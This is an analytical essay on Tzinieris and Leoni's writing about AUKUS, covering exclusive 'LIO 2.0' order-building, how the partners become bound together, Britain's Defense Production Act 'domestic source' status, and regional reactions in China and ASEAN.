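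Tzinieris and Leoni borrow the theory from the political scientist Kyle Lascurettes, who argued in 2020 that dominant states write the rules of international order mainly to weaken or shut out whoever threatens them most. The rules change when the threat changes, and Tzinieris and Leoni think this is happening now. The older liberal international order let even non-democratic countries take part in the world economy, though on terms that suited the United States. Its successor, which they call "LIO 2.0", is a smaller club with stricter industrial standards, closed arrangements for buying critical minerals and strategic technology, and closer military ties. As part of the same pattern, some allies keep the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE out of their 5G networks.

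AUKUS is the most exclusive of these groups because its members share a language and a long history as well as interests. These ties make it easier for them to trust each other with secrets, but also give Asian governments the impression that outsiders have come to run the region's security and that no Asian country can join. AUKUS depends on regional support to deter China, and it may lose some of that support because of who its members are.

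Secrecy is a simpler explanation for the small membership, since few governments would share submarine reactors widely, whatever their plans for world order. But secrecy alone would not explain why the United States has also been making selective agreements on minerals for electric-car batteries, which involve no military secrets. These agreements support the argument about order, though Tzinieris and Leoni acknowledge that economic protectionism is also part of the motive.

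The argument is weaker on how much technology the club can deny China. Tzinieris and Leoni write that China is already winning the research race in the vast majority of Pillar II fields. Excluding China therefore protects less than it would if China were behind. In these fields, the partners may gain more from pooling their work than from keeping it from China.

### How the partners become bound

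The second claim in *Fortress AUKUS* is that the project will tie the three countries together almost irreversibly. Tzinieris and Leoni take the idea of irreversibility from nuclear disarmament, where it refers to the cost and difficulty of undoing a step. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. A government can leave a project cheaply at the start, but leaving becomes slower and more expensive each year.

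Several things would make AUKUS difficult to leave. A shipbuilding programme creates agencies, contractors and trained workers with an interest in keeping it going. Australia will depend on foreign industry for its reactors, and its navy will find it hard to integrate with any major power except the United States. Australia also has a reputation to repair, because it dropped an earlier plan to build submarines at home and then, in 2021, a contract with France. The partners might carry on simply because they had already spent so much, even if AUKUS were no longer the best way to deal with China. Australia accepts some of this willingly, since it has long feared that the United States might abandon it and wants to keep American forces in the region.

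Sharing technology ties the partners more closely together. They plan to put AI and quantum technology from Pillar II into the submarines of Pillar I, and joint work on them will build up knowledge that no country can easily withdraw. Tzinieris and Leoni do not say what the AI would do on board. They warn that the design requires both pillars to advance in parallel, so a failure in one could badly damage the other. Separate agreements could have reached the same goals more safely.

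The French contract is also evidence against Tzinieris and Leoni's argument. Australia signed it in 2016 and cancelled it five years later, which shows that a government can abandon a huge submarine programme in its early years. They expect the embarrassment to make another cancellation less likely. That may be true of Australia, but it gives little reason to expect the same of the United States, which depends less on the project than its partners do.

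### Britain as a "domestic source"

Tzinieris and Leoni add a "third symbolic pillar", their name for the supply chains and trade rules that AUKUS depends on. It includes the Atlantic Declaration, an economic partnership that Britain and the United States announced in June 2023, and agreements on critical minerals. It also includes changes to American arms-export rules, which Washington relaxed for Britain and Australia in September 2024. The pillar also covers "domestic source" status under the US Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on mobilising industry for national defence. Companies in a country with this status can receive American government investment as if they were based in the United States.

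At the July 2023 hearing where he also spoke about AI, Leoni told the Business and Trade Committee that giving Britain this status would speed up AUKUS by building trust. Goods sold under the scheme would have to come from research, engineering and production located in Britain, which would keep untrusted suppliers, such as Chinese ones, out of the supply chain. British firms, including small ones, would gain contracts.

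The phrase "reasonable expectations" worried Leoni. The United States might expect Britain to supply critical goods in a war or crisis, and he asked whether this could become the kind of pressure Britain had felt over Huawei. Britain might then run short of those goods itself, as some European countries had run short of ammunition after sending it to Ukraine. The arrangement could also limit trade with China and fit badly with Britain's hopes for closer ties in Asia.

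Canada already had the status. Leoni reported that Canadian suppliers had received only about $50 million in contracts, and that he and Tzinieris had found no Canadian law making the commitment more binding. Canada's experience therefore doesn't support predictions of large benefits or large risks. Asked to score the Atlantic Declaration out of ten, Leoni placed himself in the middle because he saw it as one more step in a steady integration of the three countries. The other witnesses who gave a number chose two and three.

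One committee member pointed out that Congress had removed the measure from a bill the year before. Leoni thought it was very likely to pass under Biden, and in March 2024 he told the Joint Committee that Britain and Australia had both gained the status. By then he was also less worried about the economic cost of taking a side. China was only Britain's fifth-largest trading partner, he said, so Britain would not lose too much for now. He still wanted Britain to have its own reasons for its China policy. For example, it could have refused Huawei by arguing that no outside company should run a strategic network, without citing American objections.

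### Outsiders and the choice of sides

In *Shedding Light on Chinese Thinking on AUKUS*, Tzinieris, Leoni and Blachford studied the debate among Chinese decision-makers and found four main concerns: an arms race, nuclear risks, containment, and a return to a Cold War mentality. They judge some of these concerns "real and valid" and say that recognising them does not mean appeasing China. Leoni had been more doubtful in the 2023 interview, saying that one never knows whether Beijing is really worried or is issuing statements for the sake of it. He also noted that the submarines were a long way off.

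*Fortress AUKUS* gives a reason to take the fear of an arms race seriously, because the partners have never clearly defined what AUKUS is meant to deter, and China may read a defensive measure as preparation for attack and respond in kind. This concern about vagueness seems to conflict with Leoni's praise for Chinese ambiguity a few months later. The two views are compatible if being vague about other countries' wars is safer than being vague about one's own weapons, but he does not make that distinction.

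The effect on the rest of Asia is harder to establish. Tzinieris and Leoni say that AUKUS forces countries to align with Washington or be "non-aligned", and they quote Singapore's then prime minister, Lee Hsien Loong, warning against groups that make countries take sides. But the quotation comes from a 2020 publication that predates AUKUS, and Singapore was among the governments that initially supported the pact. India has not had to choose, since it belongs to the Quad while keeping its strategic autonomy and uses such groups for its own purposes.

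Leoni and Tzinieris had described these reactions more fully in *To Exclude or Not to Exclude* (2023), an essay for Security and Defence PLuS. They reported that, among the members of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, Malaysia and Indonesia were openly concerned, the Philippines, Vietnam and Singapore were supportive, and others said little. They quoted the scholar Mingjiang Li's conclusion that the region as a whole had "cautiously accepted" AUKUS. This account is milder than the one in the later article.

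The essay also left AUKUS's future more open. It already contained the ideas of order-engineering and LIO 2.0, but dependence on the United States was a smaller theme, and much of the text considered ways to include other countries. Japan seemed the only plausible full partner if the group stayed focused on strategic weapons, though looser forms of membership could bring in South Korea, Canada or New Zealand. The essay suggested that Washington might do better to narrow AUKUS to technology and put more effort into supporting ASEAN.

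Part of that has begun to happen. In April 2024 the partners said they were considering Japan for some Pillar II projects, and Canada and South Korea have also come up as possible collaborators. AUKUS is therefore exclusive in its submarine work but less so in its technology work. Tzinieris and Leoni allow for this in *Fortress AUKUS*, where they say technology sharing suits looser cooperation.

However, Pillar II has so far done little to attract newcomers. In April 2026 the House of Commons Defence Committee found that it had made a disappointing start and would struggle to restore its credibility. The committee wanted new capabilities to reach the armed forces urgently. Leoni had warned three years earlier that reluctance to share sensitive technology could hold the partners back, but his hope that Pillar II would deliver early now looks optimistic.
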